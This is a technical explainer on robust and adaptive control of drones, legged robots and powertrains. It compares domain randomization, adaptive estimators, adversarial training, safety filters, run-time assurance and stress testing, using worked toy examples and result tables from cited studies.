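The first term is the offset that the wind causes, and the second is the drift from reacting to sensor errors. The sum is smallest where k³/(2 − k)² = D²/s², so a wider range of winds in training leads to a higher gain. With s = 5 centimeters, the results are:

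| Spread of training winds (D) | Best gain | Typical drift in still air | Average offset in a steady wind of 20 cm per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm per step | 0.31 | 2.1 cm | 65 cm |
| 5 cm per step | 1.00 | 5.0 cm | 20 cm |
| 20 cm per step | 1.53 | 9.0 cm | 13 cm |

The controller in the top row drifts far off in a steady wind. The one in the bottom row holds its position better in the wind but overcorrects in still air. An adaptive controller can avoid this trade-off by estimating the steady wind and canceling it, so its gain can stay low. This explanation is only partial for the real drones, because both teams gave their networks a short history of observations. Even the controllers without a separate estimator could have learned to infer the disturbance from that history.

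Gräfe and colleagues recommend randomization ranges of 10 to 20 percent for mass, inertia, motor response and thrust. They had already measured their drone's properties, and their hover test lasted only a few seconds, without wind or a payload. They also did not retune the reward for each amount of randomization, and doing so might have improved the weaker results. For another machine, their method is more useful than their numbers. A builder can train the same controller with several range widths and measure position error and variation in commands. If the variation rises sharply, the ranges are probably too wide.

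### Several estimators on one drone

A builder who opts for adaptation still has to choose an estimator. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, compared several on a real Crazyflie. Their own estimator describes the unknown force as a weighted sum of 25 cosine waves:

force ≈ (1/25) · Σ αᵢ cos(σ wᵢ·z + bᵢ)

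Here z contains the drone's velocity, its orientation and its last command, while wᵢ and bᵢ are fixed random numbers. As in Neural-Fly, the drone updates the weights αᵢ in flight. It also updates σ, which sets how sharply the force can change with the drone's motion, so the waves themselves can adjust to a new kind of disturbance. A neural network receives the weights and σ as inputs and chooses the command. Training this network takes 50 seconds on one graphics card, because the differentiable simulator lets the program calculate the gradient directly.

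For comparison, the team flew DATT, an existing learned controller, with two estimators, one from L1 adaptive control and the other a neural network in the style of Rapid Motor Adaptation. They also tested model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model of the drone. The table shows the typical position error in centimeters under ground effect, wind and an added payload. For the ground effect, the drone flew 7 centimeters above a box for part of its path. The wind varied between 1.5 and 2.5 meters per second, and the payload was a hanging weight of 6 grams, 20 percent of the drone's mass.

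| Controller | Ground effect | Wind | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATT with L1 estimator | 7.12 | 9.95 | 7.37 |
| DATT with estimator in the style of RMA | 8.64 | 9.39 | 7.20 |
| Model predictive control with L1 estimator | 9.72 | 10.99 | 9.73 |
| Model predictive control with cosine waves | 8.25 | 9.91 | 7.21 |
| New method | 6.41 | 8.80 | 6.68 |
| New method without updates in flight | 14.41 | 10.78 | 15.20 |

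The new method had the lowest error in every condition. The ranking of the older estimators depended on the disturbance. With DATT, L1 did better near the box and the neural network did better in wind.

Updates in flight reduced the new method's error by 56 percent in ground effect and under the payload but by only 18 percent in wind. An estimator has less time to adjust to a changing wind than to a hanging payload, but the winds were also slow and covered a narrow range, which may have left less to correct. The version without updates is not a fair substitute for domain randomization, because its network had learned to rely on estimated weights and then received fixed ones. Receiving fixed values also hurt the base policy in the RMA experiments.

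The lead over the other controllers was up to 70 percent in simulation but at most 34 percent on the real drone. Noisy flight data, which led the team to make the updates five times smaller, probably explains part of the difference. DATT's training may explain another part, because it covered only disturbances of up to 2 meters per second squared on each axis. Zhou and colleagues say that this range can't represent some of the changing disturbances in their simulations. They offer no stability guarantee and warn that the method could suffer from bursting, sudden oscillations that adaptive controllers can develop when conditions change quickly. None of the controllers had trained against an adversary.

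### When plain training won

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) compared a robust method and an adaptive method with plain training on six simulated tasks, including a pole on a cart, a hopper and HalfCheetah. They varied physical parameters such as mass, length, motor power and friction, but applied no wind or pushes.

The robust method, EPOpt, simulates many episodes with different parameters and trains only on the worst of them. The adaptive method, RL², gives a recurrent network its past states, actions and rewards, and the network must infer the conditions from them. Both methods need an underlying training algorithm, so each was combined with two standard ones, A2C and PPO. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks. In the results for similar conditions, every controller was trained on randomized parameters,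 so plain training there amounts to domain randomization.

| Method | Network | Success in conditions similar to training | Success in different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 77% | 64% |
| A2C | Recurrent | 72% | 61% |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 71% | 48% |
| PPO | Recurrent | 41% | 22% |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85% | 59% |
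| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 30% | 21% |

Packer and colleagues conclude that plain training usually generalizes better than the specialized methods. The exception was EPOpt with PPO and a feed-forward network, which beat plain PPO in both columns. Its advantage came from the three tasks with continuous commands, and it did worse than PPO on the other three. On Hopper, one of the continuous tasks, it nearly doubled PPO's success rate in similar conditions.

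The test gave EPOpt little data for worst-case training, its main purpose. Training lasted 15,000 episodes, split into 150 rounds of 100. EPOpt trained on all episodes in the first 100 rounds and on the worst ten from each of the remaining 50, so it trained on only 500 episodes in the worst-case stage.

RL² could use only the recurrent network, which also made plain PPO much worse. But plain A2C did well with the same type of network, so the architecture can't fully explain RL²'s poor performance. Packer and colleagues suggest that the controller needs more built-in structure to learn useful facts about its environment. Rapid Motor Adaptation, which later did better than domain randomization, has such structure because its estimator is trained on the true conditions. Its success was on a different task and doesn't overturn the older result, but it suggests that RL² failed because of how it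 learned to adapt, not because of a problem with adaptation in general.

The same robust method's success rate ranged from 8 to 85 percent when the researchers changed only the underlying algorithm. Testing a new method on one algorithm may therefore provide little evidence of how it will perform on another. Robust Gymnasium gives researchers a common platform for repeating such comparisons with disturbances as well as changed parameters.

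### Training adaptation for its hardest conditions

Adaptive controllers usually train for the best average over all conditions, so they can neglect rare and difficult ones. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, combine adaptation with the aim of the adversarial approach. They maximize

J_α = E[ V(e) | e is among the worst share α of conditions ]

where e stands for the hidden conditions, such as a robot's mass, and V(e) is the expected return of the adaptive controller under them. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the single worst case. Most of their tests use α = 0.05.

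The direct way to optimize J_α is to simulate many conditions and train only on the worst 5 percent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, when the worst episodes are selected instead, the usual baseline distorts the gradient, because changing the controller also changes how likely a bad episode is. Greenberg and colleagues prove that selecting conditions avoids this problem, because the controller does not affect which payload the simulator draws and so cannot change the probability of each condition. The proof for the input-dependent baseline uses exogeneity in the same way.

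However, training on 5 percent of the data can make the variance of the gradient 20 times larger. The paper's algorithm, RoML, instead draws difficult conditions more often. In each round, it does the following:

1. It draws conditions from the current sampling distribution and lets the controller adapt to each.
2. It trains the controller on all of the resulting data.
3. It picks out the conditions with the lowest returns, typically the bottom fifth.
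4. It shifts the sampling distribution toward them.

RoML corrects for the oversampling when it identifies which returns would be in the worst 5 percent under the original distribution. It changes only which conditions are sampled, so users can add it to an existing adaptive method without changing that method's settings.

The paper's HalfCheetah tests come close to comparing robustness, adaptation and their combination. The table shows the average return in the worst 5 percent of 1,000 test conditions.

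| Method | Varying mass | Varying mass, head size and damping | Ten varying parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeSoR: trains for the worst episodes, without an adaptive method | 902 | 478 | 637 |
| PAIRED: an adversary designs the training conditions | 438 | 218 | 229 |
| VariBAD: adaptation, trained for the average | 1072 | 835 | 1126 |
| VariBAD trained only on the worst 5 percent | 38 | 76 | 120 |
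| VariBAD with RoML | 1259 | 935 | 1227 |

Adaptation alone beat both methods that aimed only at robustness, and adaptation with RoML beat every other method. CeSoR and PAIRED ran with the settings from their original papers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Training on the worst 5 percent failed almost completely, which shows how much the results depend on how difficult conditions are selected. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that this training left too little data for each update.

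In all 18 experiments on simulated robots, RoML raised the return in the worst conditions. Some gains were negligible, such as a rise from 1140 to 1141 with a standard deviation of about 30. The average return improved in only five of the experiments.

In a navigation task from the same paper, an agent can reach its goal by a short route across an uncovered bridge or by a longer, safer route. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and the agent isn't told how hard it is raining. An agent trained with VariBAD tried the short route and occasionally fell off the bridge. When RoML was added, the agent learned to take the longer route. Adaptation alone can fall short here because an agent that infers the rain from how it slips may fall off the bridge before it can adjust.

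RoML works only if engineers can choose the training conditions and know how often each occurs. They also have to choose the general shape of the sampling distribution. If a robot struggles with both very light and very heavy payloads, a distribution with one peak can't concentrate on both. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports better returns than RoML in the worst conditions on two of these HalfCheetah tasks, without the loss in average return. On the task with varying mass, the newer method's average return was about 10 percent higher than RoML's. These results also come from simulation.

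### Combining all three on the one-line system

RoML makes the hidden conditions harder but doesn't alter the evidence the controller uses to infer them. An adversary can also mislead the controller by adding an error to the estimate of those conditions before the controller receives it. A-RMA, the version of Rapid Motor Adaptation for two-legged robots, does a milder version of this by training its controller with the estimator's natural errors, whereas an adversary would search for the most harmful errors within a limit.

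None of the studies above tests all three approaches on the same machine, but the one-line system is small enough to combine them by hand. Suppose the adversary can

- push the drone by at most W per step,
- change the push by at most δ from one step to the next,
- falsify the estimate of the last push by at most ε, and
- falsify the reading of a wind sensor by at most μ.

The controller corrects all past drift, then subtracts a share c of the estimate and a share s of the sensor reading. If c and s add up to at most 1, the largest possible drift is

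(1 − c − s) · W + c · (δ + ε) + s · μ

This is a weighted average of W, δ + ε and μ, so it is smallest when the controller puts all the weight on the smallest of the three. Shares that add up to more than 1 make the result worse. The best controller of this form therefore follows only one of the worst-case, adaptive and measuring rules.

For example, take W = 0.4 meters, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.05. The controller should rely on the sensor, which limits the drift to 0.05 meters. If the sensor can stick at the wrong extreme, μ rises to 0.8, and the controller should instead rely on the estimate, which limits the drift to 0.15 meters. If the wind can also reverse at full strength in one step, δ rises to 0.8 too, and the controller should ignore both sources and accept a drift of up to 0.4 meters.

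The limits on the adversary determine which approach the controller learns. If the adversary can break the sensor and the estimator in every episode, the controller learns to ignore them even when both work well. Engineers can avoid this by basing the limits on measured errors and simulating faults in only some episodes. The controller also needs a history of readings so that it can learn to switch approaches when the sensor readings don't match the drone's motion.

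## Limiting learned corrections at run time

A controller that has learned to switch approaches can still act on a broken sensor or a late estimate for several steps before it switches. Engineers can limit the harm in those steps by capping how far the learned correction can move the motor command away from that of a worst-case controller. The cap is a fixed rule, so the resulting guarantee doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

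### Clipping the correction

On the one-line system with W = 0.4 and L = 0.6, the worst-case rule u = −x keeps the drone within 0.4 meters of its mark. The safe limit leaves another L − W = 0.2 meters, which a learned or measured correction c can use:

u(t) = −x(t) − c(t), with c(t) clipped to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The drone's next position is w(t) − c(t). The wind contributes at most 0.4 meters and the correction at most 0.2, so the drone never drifts more than 0.6 meters. This bound holds whether c comes from a disturbance observer, a wind sensor or a large neural network, even if c is completely wrong.

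An accurate correction cancels a constant push of 0.15 and halves a push of 0.4. The table gives the drone's largest distance from its mark, in meters, after the first step. The wind sensor is the same as in the comparison of the unclipped rules.

| Disturbance | Worst-case rule | Adaptive rule, clipped | Measuring rule, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Constant push of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
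| Push alternating between +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Constant push of −0.4, wind sensor stuck at +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Push alternating between +0.5 and −0.5 (beyond the bound) | 0.5 | 0.7 (unsafe) | 0.3 |

Without clipping, the alternating push and the stuck sensor each left the drone 0.8 meters off.

Engineers can also limit how strongly the controller reacts to past pushes. The safe version of online nonstochastic control keeps the weight M between −0.5 and 0.5, so it cancels at most half of a constant push, even a push of 0.15 that the clipped rule would cancel completely. *Safety Filter for Robust Disturbance Rejection via Online Optimization* (2024) likewise restricts the weights of a learned correction to a set that keeps an uncertain system stable. Such a restriction can prevent the learned correction and the machine's motion from amplifying each other, which can make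 a clipped correction swing from one end of its range to the other indefinitely.

### A monitor acts one step too late

If engineers leave the correction unlimited and rely on a monitor to switch it off after a large error, the monitor can act too late. Suppose a steady wind of 0.4 blows and the unclipped adaptive rule cancels it perfectly. The wind then reverses, and the drone jumps from its mark to 0.8 meters away in a single step. The monitor switches the correction off, which keeps the drone within 0.4 meters from the next step on, but the drone has already passed its safe limit.

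A stricter threshold would not help, because the error just before the reversal was zero. A wind sensor that sticks in a steady wind produces the same sequence. To prevent the failure, a check has to examine each command before the motors carry it out and calculate where the worst wind could then push the drone. The clipping rule uses that calculation to set its range. A monitor is still useful alongside clipping. For example, if a stuck sensor holds the drone 0.6 meters off, switching off the correction brings it back within 0.4 meters.

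### What clipping costs

The clipped correction can use the whole margin between W and L, leaving none if W is wrong. If the wind can actually push the drone 0.5 meters, a wrong correction can take it to 0.7, while u = −x alone would keep it within 0.5. But under a constant push of 0.7, an accurate correction holds the drone 0.5 meters from its mark instead of 0.7.

The range can be narrower than 0.2. A correction clipped at C meters cancels steady pushes of up to C, and the drone stays safe in winds of up to 0.6 − C. With C = 0.1, the drone would survive the underestimated wind but cancel steady pushes only half as strong as with C = 0.2. The choice of C depends on how good the evidence for W is.

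Errors in the model of the machine also use up the margin. If a worn motor delivers only 80 percent of each command, then

x(t+1) = 0.2 x(t) − 0.8 c(t) + w(t)

and the largest drift is (0.4 + 0.8C)/0.8. With C = 0.2, this is 0.7 meters, so the drone is unsafe although the wind stays within its bound. Reducing C to 0.1 brings the limit back to 0.6. Engineers therefore need a bound on the model's error as well as on the wind.

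### A limited learned correction in a powertrain

A car's powertrain carries torque to the wheels through flexible shafts and gears. A sudden change in torque makes the shafts vibrate, and backlash, the play between the gears, adds a jolt whenever the teeth meet again. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this vibration with the sum of a conventional and a learned command:

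u = u_model + u_learned

The conventional command comes from an H2 controller, which minimizes an average cost for a linear model, as the gain of 0.618 does for the one-line system. The learned command comes from a small network trained in simulation with masses, damping and backlash that varied by up to 50 percent. The network's output layer saturates, so the learned command can't exceed a fixed size ū.

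Yonezawa and colleagues prove that the combined state of the powertrain and its controller approaches a region around the target whose size is at most

K₁w̄ + K₂ū + K₃Δ̄

Here w̄ is the largest outside input, including changes in the target, and Δ̄ is the largest difference between the real machine and the linear model. The constants depend only on the model and the conventional controller, so engineers can calculate the bound before training the network. The same kind of formula applies to the clipped drone, with all three constants equal to 1.

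The assumption about Δ̄ needs the most care. The width of the gap and the stiffness of the drivetrain limit the force from backlash, but the effect of a wrong mass or damping value grows with the motion, just as the worn motor's error grows with the command. Yonezawa and colleagues assume that Δ̄ holds within the operating region, so before relying on the proof, a builder must check that the calculated region lies inside the region where Δ̄ is valid. The paper gives the formula but no numerical value for the test bench. The proof also treats time as continuous, although the bench's processor updates the command only every 6 milliseconds.

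The bench has three masses, a linear motor and an adjustable gap. The team ran five networks, trained from different random seeds, without further tuning. The table gives the size of the tracking error over a whole run. For methods that use a network, this is averaged over all five.

| Test | Both commands | Network alone | H2 controller alone | No control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench, 5 mm of backlash | 0.234 | 0.400 | 0.263 | 0.739 |
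| Bench, 7.5 mm of backlash | 0.361 | 0.546 | 0.369 | 1.119 |
| Simulation, exact linear model | 0.796 | 0.979 | 0.589 | 2.694 |
| Simulation, random parameters | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0.646 | 2.033 |
| Simulation, extreme parameters | 1.091 | 1.478 | 1.670 | 3.600 |

On the bench, adding the network reduced the H2 controller's error by 11 percent with the smaller gap but only 2 percent with the larger one. In simulation, the network made the average result worse under random parameters but much better under extreme ones, so its main benefit is protection against unusual machines. Bench recordings show that the network helps partly by softening the impact when the gap closes. When the gap briefly opened, the network's command opposed the H2 controller's and slowed the motor.

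The combined controller still overshot its target more on the bench than in simulation. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect the cause is friction and spring behavior that their simulator leaves out. They did not compare different values of ū, so the experiments don't show how much a tighter limit would reduce performance.

### The safe set as a game against the disturbance

The clipping range was easy to find because the one-line drone can correct any drift in one step. A faster or heavier machine may need many steps to stop, and a command that looks harmless now can make a later failure unavoidable. A safety filter has to detect such commands. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds them by treating safety as a game. On the one-line system, the game's equation is

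V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over w, of V(x + u + w) }

where g(x) = 0.6 − |x| is the present distance to the safe limit. V(x) is the smallest distance that the controller can guarantee from now on against the worst wind. The wind has the advantage of responding to the command u. The safe set consists of all states where V is at least zero. From any state outside it, the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

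If the motors can correct at least 0.4 meters per step, the solution is

V(x) = min(0.6 − |x|, 0.2)

and every position up to 0.6 meters from the mark is in the safe set. Now suppose the motors can correct only 0.3 meters. The calculation starts with all positions within 0.6 meters and repeatedly removes those from which the worst push could leave the remaining set. The set shrinks to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 meters, and in the fourth round it disappears. A drone that starts on its mark survives three pushes of 0.4 and fails on the fourth.

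The simplest filter allows the learned command if every possible next state is in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes a fallback controller's command. On the one-line drone, it allows any command with |x + u| ≤ 0.2 and otherwise uses u = −x. In a steady wind of 0.4, this filter rejects the full correction and leaves the drone 0.4 meters off, whereas clipping leaves it 0.2 meters off. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, point out that such filters can also switch abruptly between commands. Their method first finds all the safe commands in a given state, then modifies the original command to obtain one of them.

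The main obstacle is computation, since a grid with 100 points per state variable needs a trillion points for six variables. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at five or six variables, while an accurate model needs 12 for a flying drone and 30 to 50 for a legged robot.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. The filter chooses the command closest to the learned one that satisfies a condition on h. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the condition for a system that moves in steps as

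min over w of h(next state) ≥ β(h(x))

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. The condition limits how much of the safety margin the machine may lose in one step. Oh and colleagues prove that the game's solution V can serve as h whenever β(r) ≤ r.

On the one-line drone, take h = V and β(r) = sr, with s between 0 and 1. While the drone is within 0.4 meters of its mark, the condition becomes

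|x + u| ≤ 0.2 · (1 − s)

As s approaches 0, this becomes the clipping rule. With s = 1, the drone is not allowed to lose any margin, which leaves only the worst-case rule u = −x. A designer can therefore choose s to limit how much of the margin the learned correction uses in one step.

When time is continuous, the condition applies to the rate at which h changes:

max over u, min over w, of dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

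Suppose a drone moves toward a wall at speed u + w, where u is the commanded speed and w is a disturbance of at most W = 0.4 meters per second. If h is the distance to the wall and α(h) = h, the command must satisfy u ≤ h − 0.4. At 0.6 meters from the wall, the controller can command up to 0.2 meters per second toward it. At 0.4 meters, the controller can't command any motion toward the wall, and at the wall it must command at least 0.4 meters per second away from it.

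For complicated machines, designers often subtract an upper estimate of the disturbance's effect instead of calculating the worst case exactly. Oh and colleagues note that this can make the safe region smaller than necessary. In *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025) extend the method to disturbances that change abruptly or act in directions the motors can't directly oppose. They tested it only in simulation.

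### Learned filters for robots with many state variables

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) replaces the grid with a fallback controller trained against an adversary in simulation. According to the team's *ISAACS poster*, training also ranks versions of the controller and adversary networks by how often they beat all opponents, which reduces the risk of overfitting to one adversary.

Neither network guarantees safety, so the filter checks each learned command while the machine runs:

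1. It predicts the states that the command could lead to.
2. It simulates the fallback controller from there under every disturbance within the bound.
3. It allows the command if all of the predicted motion is safe.
4. Otherwise, it continues with the last fallback plan that passed the check.

Hsu and colleagues tested this check in a race car simulator with five state variables. The car never failed with the check, even under the worst disturbance they could calculate, but it occasionally failed when they used the learned networks alone. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the guarantee covers a fixed number of steps. The filter is also cautious because it considers every possible disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues report that it intervened five times as often as the least restrictive filter.

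Their own gameplay filter simulates a single match between the fallback controller and the learned adversary before each command. If the robot reaches a stable stance within the time limit without falling, the fallback wins and the filter allows the command. The robot can stay in this stance, so the guarantee doesn't run out. The simulation is fast enough for a robot with 36 state variables, and the team used the filter on two types of real four-legged robot, on unfamiliar terrain and while people tugged at them. But a win against a learned adversary doesn't prove safety, because the adversary may have missed the worst disturbance. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training method converges to a local equilibrium, but a stronger adversary could still exist elsewhere.

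Oh and colleagues apply their barrier condition to the same number of variables. One network estimates the future safety margin for each combination of state, command and disturbance, and another estimates the most harmful disturbance, so the filter needs no equations of motion. In simulation, an adversary pushed a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with up to 50 newtons. A trial counted as a failure if a corner of its torso came within 10 centimeters of the ground.

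| Filter | Trials without failure |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Switching to the fallback controller | 38% |
| Learned barrier condition | 100% |

The switching filter intervened late and often, which made the robot shake and stopped it from making progress. The comparison favors the barrier filter because the test disturbances came from the same adversary network that this filter uses for its predictions. An adversary trained against the finished filter would be a harder test. Even with the original adversary, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

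A safety filter sometimes needs to keep a robot safe after it reaches its goal, as well as on the way there. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a Go2 that has to jump a 25-centimeter gap. A filter that requires safety only until the robot reaches the far side often gets it across but lets it fall on landing. The paper's filter also requires the robot to stay safe afterward, and it succeeded significantly more often under simulated pushes of up to 30 newtons. The team also ran experiments on a real robot.

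Engineers without a reliable simulator can train a filter in a model learned from data. The adversary might then win by steering the model into situations where its predictions are meaningless. To prevent this, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) ends a simulated episode as soon as it leaves the range the data support.

### Updating the disturbance bound in flight

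A fixed bound must cover the worst day, so it restricts the controller unnecessarily on calm ones. Some filters replace it with a range that they update in flight. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, uses a disturbance observer that supplies both an estimate ŵ and an error radius r. The true disturbance should lie between ŵ − r and ŵ + r. On the one-line system, a command is then safe if

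|x + u + ŵ| ≤ L − r

If the wind changes by at most 0.05 meters per step and the position readings are exact, the last push predicts the next one to within r = 0.05. The controller can then fully cancel a steady wind of 0.4 instead of only halving it. It can also deliberately hover up to 0.55 meters from the mark, perhaps to inspect something there.

That freedom is dangerous if r is too small. Suppose the drone aims for a point 0.55 meters from its mark and the wind changes by 0.2 instead of 0.05. The drone ends up 0.75 meters away, and the filter gives no warning because the command met its condition. Fikri's method assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance changes, so engineers need evidence for that limit, as they do for W.

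The controller can also update W itself, for example by setting it to the largest push so far plus 0.05. This works if no push exceeds the previous largest by more than 0.05. The risk is greatest after a long calm. If the largest push so far was 0.1, W is 0.15 and the clipping range widens to 0.45. A sudden gust of 0.4 combined with a wrong correction can then take the drone to 0.85 meters. It would be safer to let new data raise W but never lower it below the value that the weather records support. A push of 0.5 would then narrow the range from 0.2 to 0.1. A wrong correction could still take the drone to 0.7 meters during the first push of that size, but not during later ones.

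The same risk arises when a filter adjusts to other conditions. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a driving filter whose learned safety value takes the current conditions as an input. At each step, the filter compares 129 candidate commands and chooses the one closest to the driver's among those that meet the safety requirement. If the supplied conditions are more favorable than the real ones, the filter can allow an unsafe command.

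*Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does without an explicit bound on the disturbance by adding a reciprocal term to the barrier condition. A term such as κ/h, with κ a positive constant, grows without limit as the distance h to the boundary shrinks, so at some distance it outweighs any bounded disturbance. This works only if the motors can deliver whatever force the term requires and the controller responds continuously. The one-line drone has a full step between commands, and a push of 0.7 carries it from its mark past the safe limit before any barrier can act. In practice, then, the disturbance must still stay within what the motors can counter in time.

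### Fallback controllers and run-time assurance

The standards body ASTM describes how to build such protection into an uncrewed aircraft in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It covers any component that hasn't gone through the usual aviation checks, including a neural network, and surrounds it with four components that have:

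- The input manager checks the incoming data for errors and contradictions.
- The safety monitor decides whether the aircraft is heading for an unsafe state.
- The switch determines which controller's commands reach the aircraft.
- One or more recovery functions take over when the monitor selects them.

F3269 gives the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s as an example. The pilot is the unassured component, since a pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. When a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes control, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

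The monitor must act before the aircraft reaches its safe limit, so F3269 requires a trigger threshold inside the limit. Designers also have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Suppose a drone drifts toward a wall at 2 meters per second, the monitor and switch need 0.1 seconds, and the fallback controller can decelerate it at 8 meters per second squared. If the speed stays constant during the delay, the drone travels 0.2 meters before braking starts and another 0.25 meters before it stops. A gust that cancels half the braking force raises the total from 0.45 to 0.7 meters, so a threshold tested only in still air would be too close to the wall.

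On the one-line drone, no position threshold triggers early enough, so the monitor would have to check the learned controller's commands instead. F3269 also permits this.

A threshold too far inside the limit causes false alarms, and frequent switching can disturb the aircraft, so F3269 advises designers to prevent both. It also allows the aircraft to operate only where at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one recovery function can handle it. If the monitor works in any wind but the fallback controller has passed its checks only in winds up to 9 meters per second, the aircraft is protected only up to that speed. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to compensate for a poor controller.

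A fallback controller is easiest to choose when the machine has a safe passive state, as the InnoCube satellite does, but a walking robot has to keep balancing. The learned fallback controllers in ISAACS and the gameplay filter can do that, but F3269 requires recovery functions to meet the assurance standard that the original network could not meet. ISAACS comes closer to meeting that standard on the race car because its filter checks each fallback plan against every disturbance within the bound. The gameplay filter checks only one simulated match for a four-legged robot, so its designers would still have to show separately that the fallback controller is reliable enough.

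## Testing a controller and judging the evidence

Running a controller many times under random disturbances and counting the failures is a good way to test its reliability when failures are common. But a robot that falls only under one particular sequence of pushes can pass thousands of random trials, so testers also have to search for that sequence.

### Why a search finds what random trials miss

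Suppose a walking robot can be pushed from four directions and falls only after one specific sequence of ten pushes. A random sequence of ten pushes matches it with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, so 1,000 random trials have a 0.1 percent chance of producing a fall.

Now suppose the robot tilts a little further after each correct push, and the tester can restart the simulator from any point. The tester tries all four directions for the first push, keeps the one that causes the most tilt, and does the same for each push after it. This search needs at most 40 trials because the tester can use the tilt from trials where the robot doesn't fall, which a count of falls ignores.

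A push that has little effect on a real robot at first may matter later, so researchers often use reinforcement learning to search for harmful disturbances. They freeze the controller and train a second network, the attacker, to choose the disturbance in each state. Adversarial training uses the same kind of attacker, but the controller keeps learning too.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a way to search in simulation for the most likely failure, rather than the quickest, without any knowledge of the controller's inner workings. In the one-line system, if gusts are independent and normally distributed, a sequence becomes less likely as Σw² grows, so the most likely failure is the one with the smallest Σw². For a drone with a gain of 0.618, the most likely way to end up 0.6 meters from its mark is a build-up that ends with pushes of 0.03, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.51 meters. If the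 gusts have a standard deviation of 0.15 meters, this build-up is about three times as likely as a single push of 0.6 meters in otherwise still air.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to simulated self-driving cars, where failures are too rare for random sampling to be efficient. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tends to return failures that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same kinds. They obtained more varied failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A builder could use it to check whether a retrained controller fails where the old one succeeded.

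### Attacks on a strong four-legged robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first was a simple network that makes the robot walk without perceiving the terrain. In simulation, a learned attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis while it walked on flat ground. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no fall in 1,000 trials, but the attacker made the robot fall every time.

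The team also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. The best of them needed 4.0 seconds on average, while a version of the attacker with similarly limited information and reaction speed needed 1.38 seconds.

The second controller was much stronger. It perceives the terrain and has a memory, and it had served in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves, as part of the winning team's system. For this controller, Shi and colleagues chose limits from their experience with robots in the field:

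| What the attacker could change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed commands | ±0.5 m/s |
| Turning command | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the robot's estimated orientation | ±3° on each axis |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so the attacker needed at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to full strength.

The attacker network received the same observations as the controller. It lost a point for every step on which the robot stayed up and earned smaller rewards for tilt, shaking and overloaded motors, so it could learn from near misses. An extra penalty kept it from flipping between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. When the team instead rewarded an attacker for lowering the controller's score, as Pinto and colleagues do in training, that attacker made the robot walk badly but never made it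 fall. Much of the controller's score measures how well the robot follows commands, so an attacker can lower it without causing an accident.

No single type of attack (commands, orientation errors or forces) could topple the strong controller, but any two types combined could. On stairs, the attacker first turned the robot toward the edge and then made it fall. Shi and colleagues report only whether these attacks succeeded, not the strong controller's fall rate.

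The failures also occurred on the real robot. The team used only commands and orientation errors in the hardware test because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, and the team stopped the test before the robot hit the floor. It kept its balance when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. The simulation had predicted both results, although the paper doesn't state how often the team repeated the hardware test.

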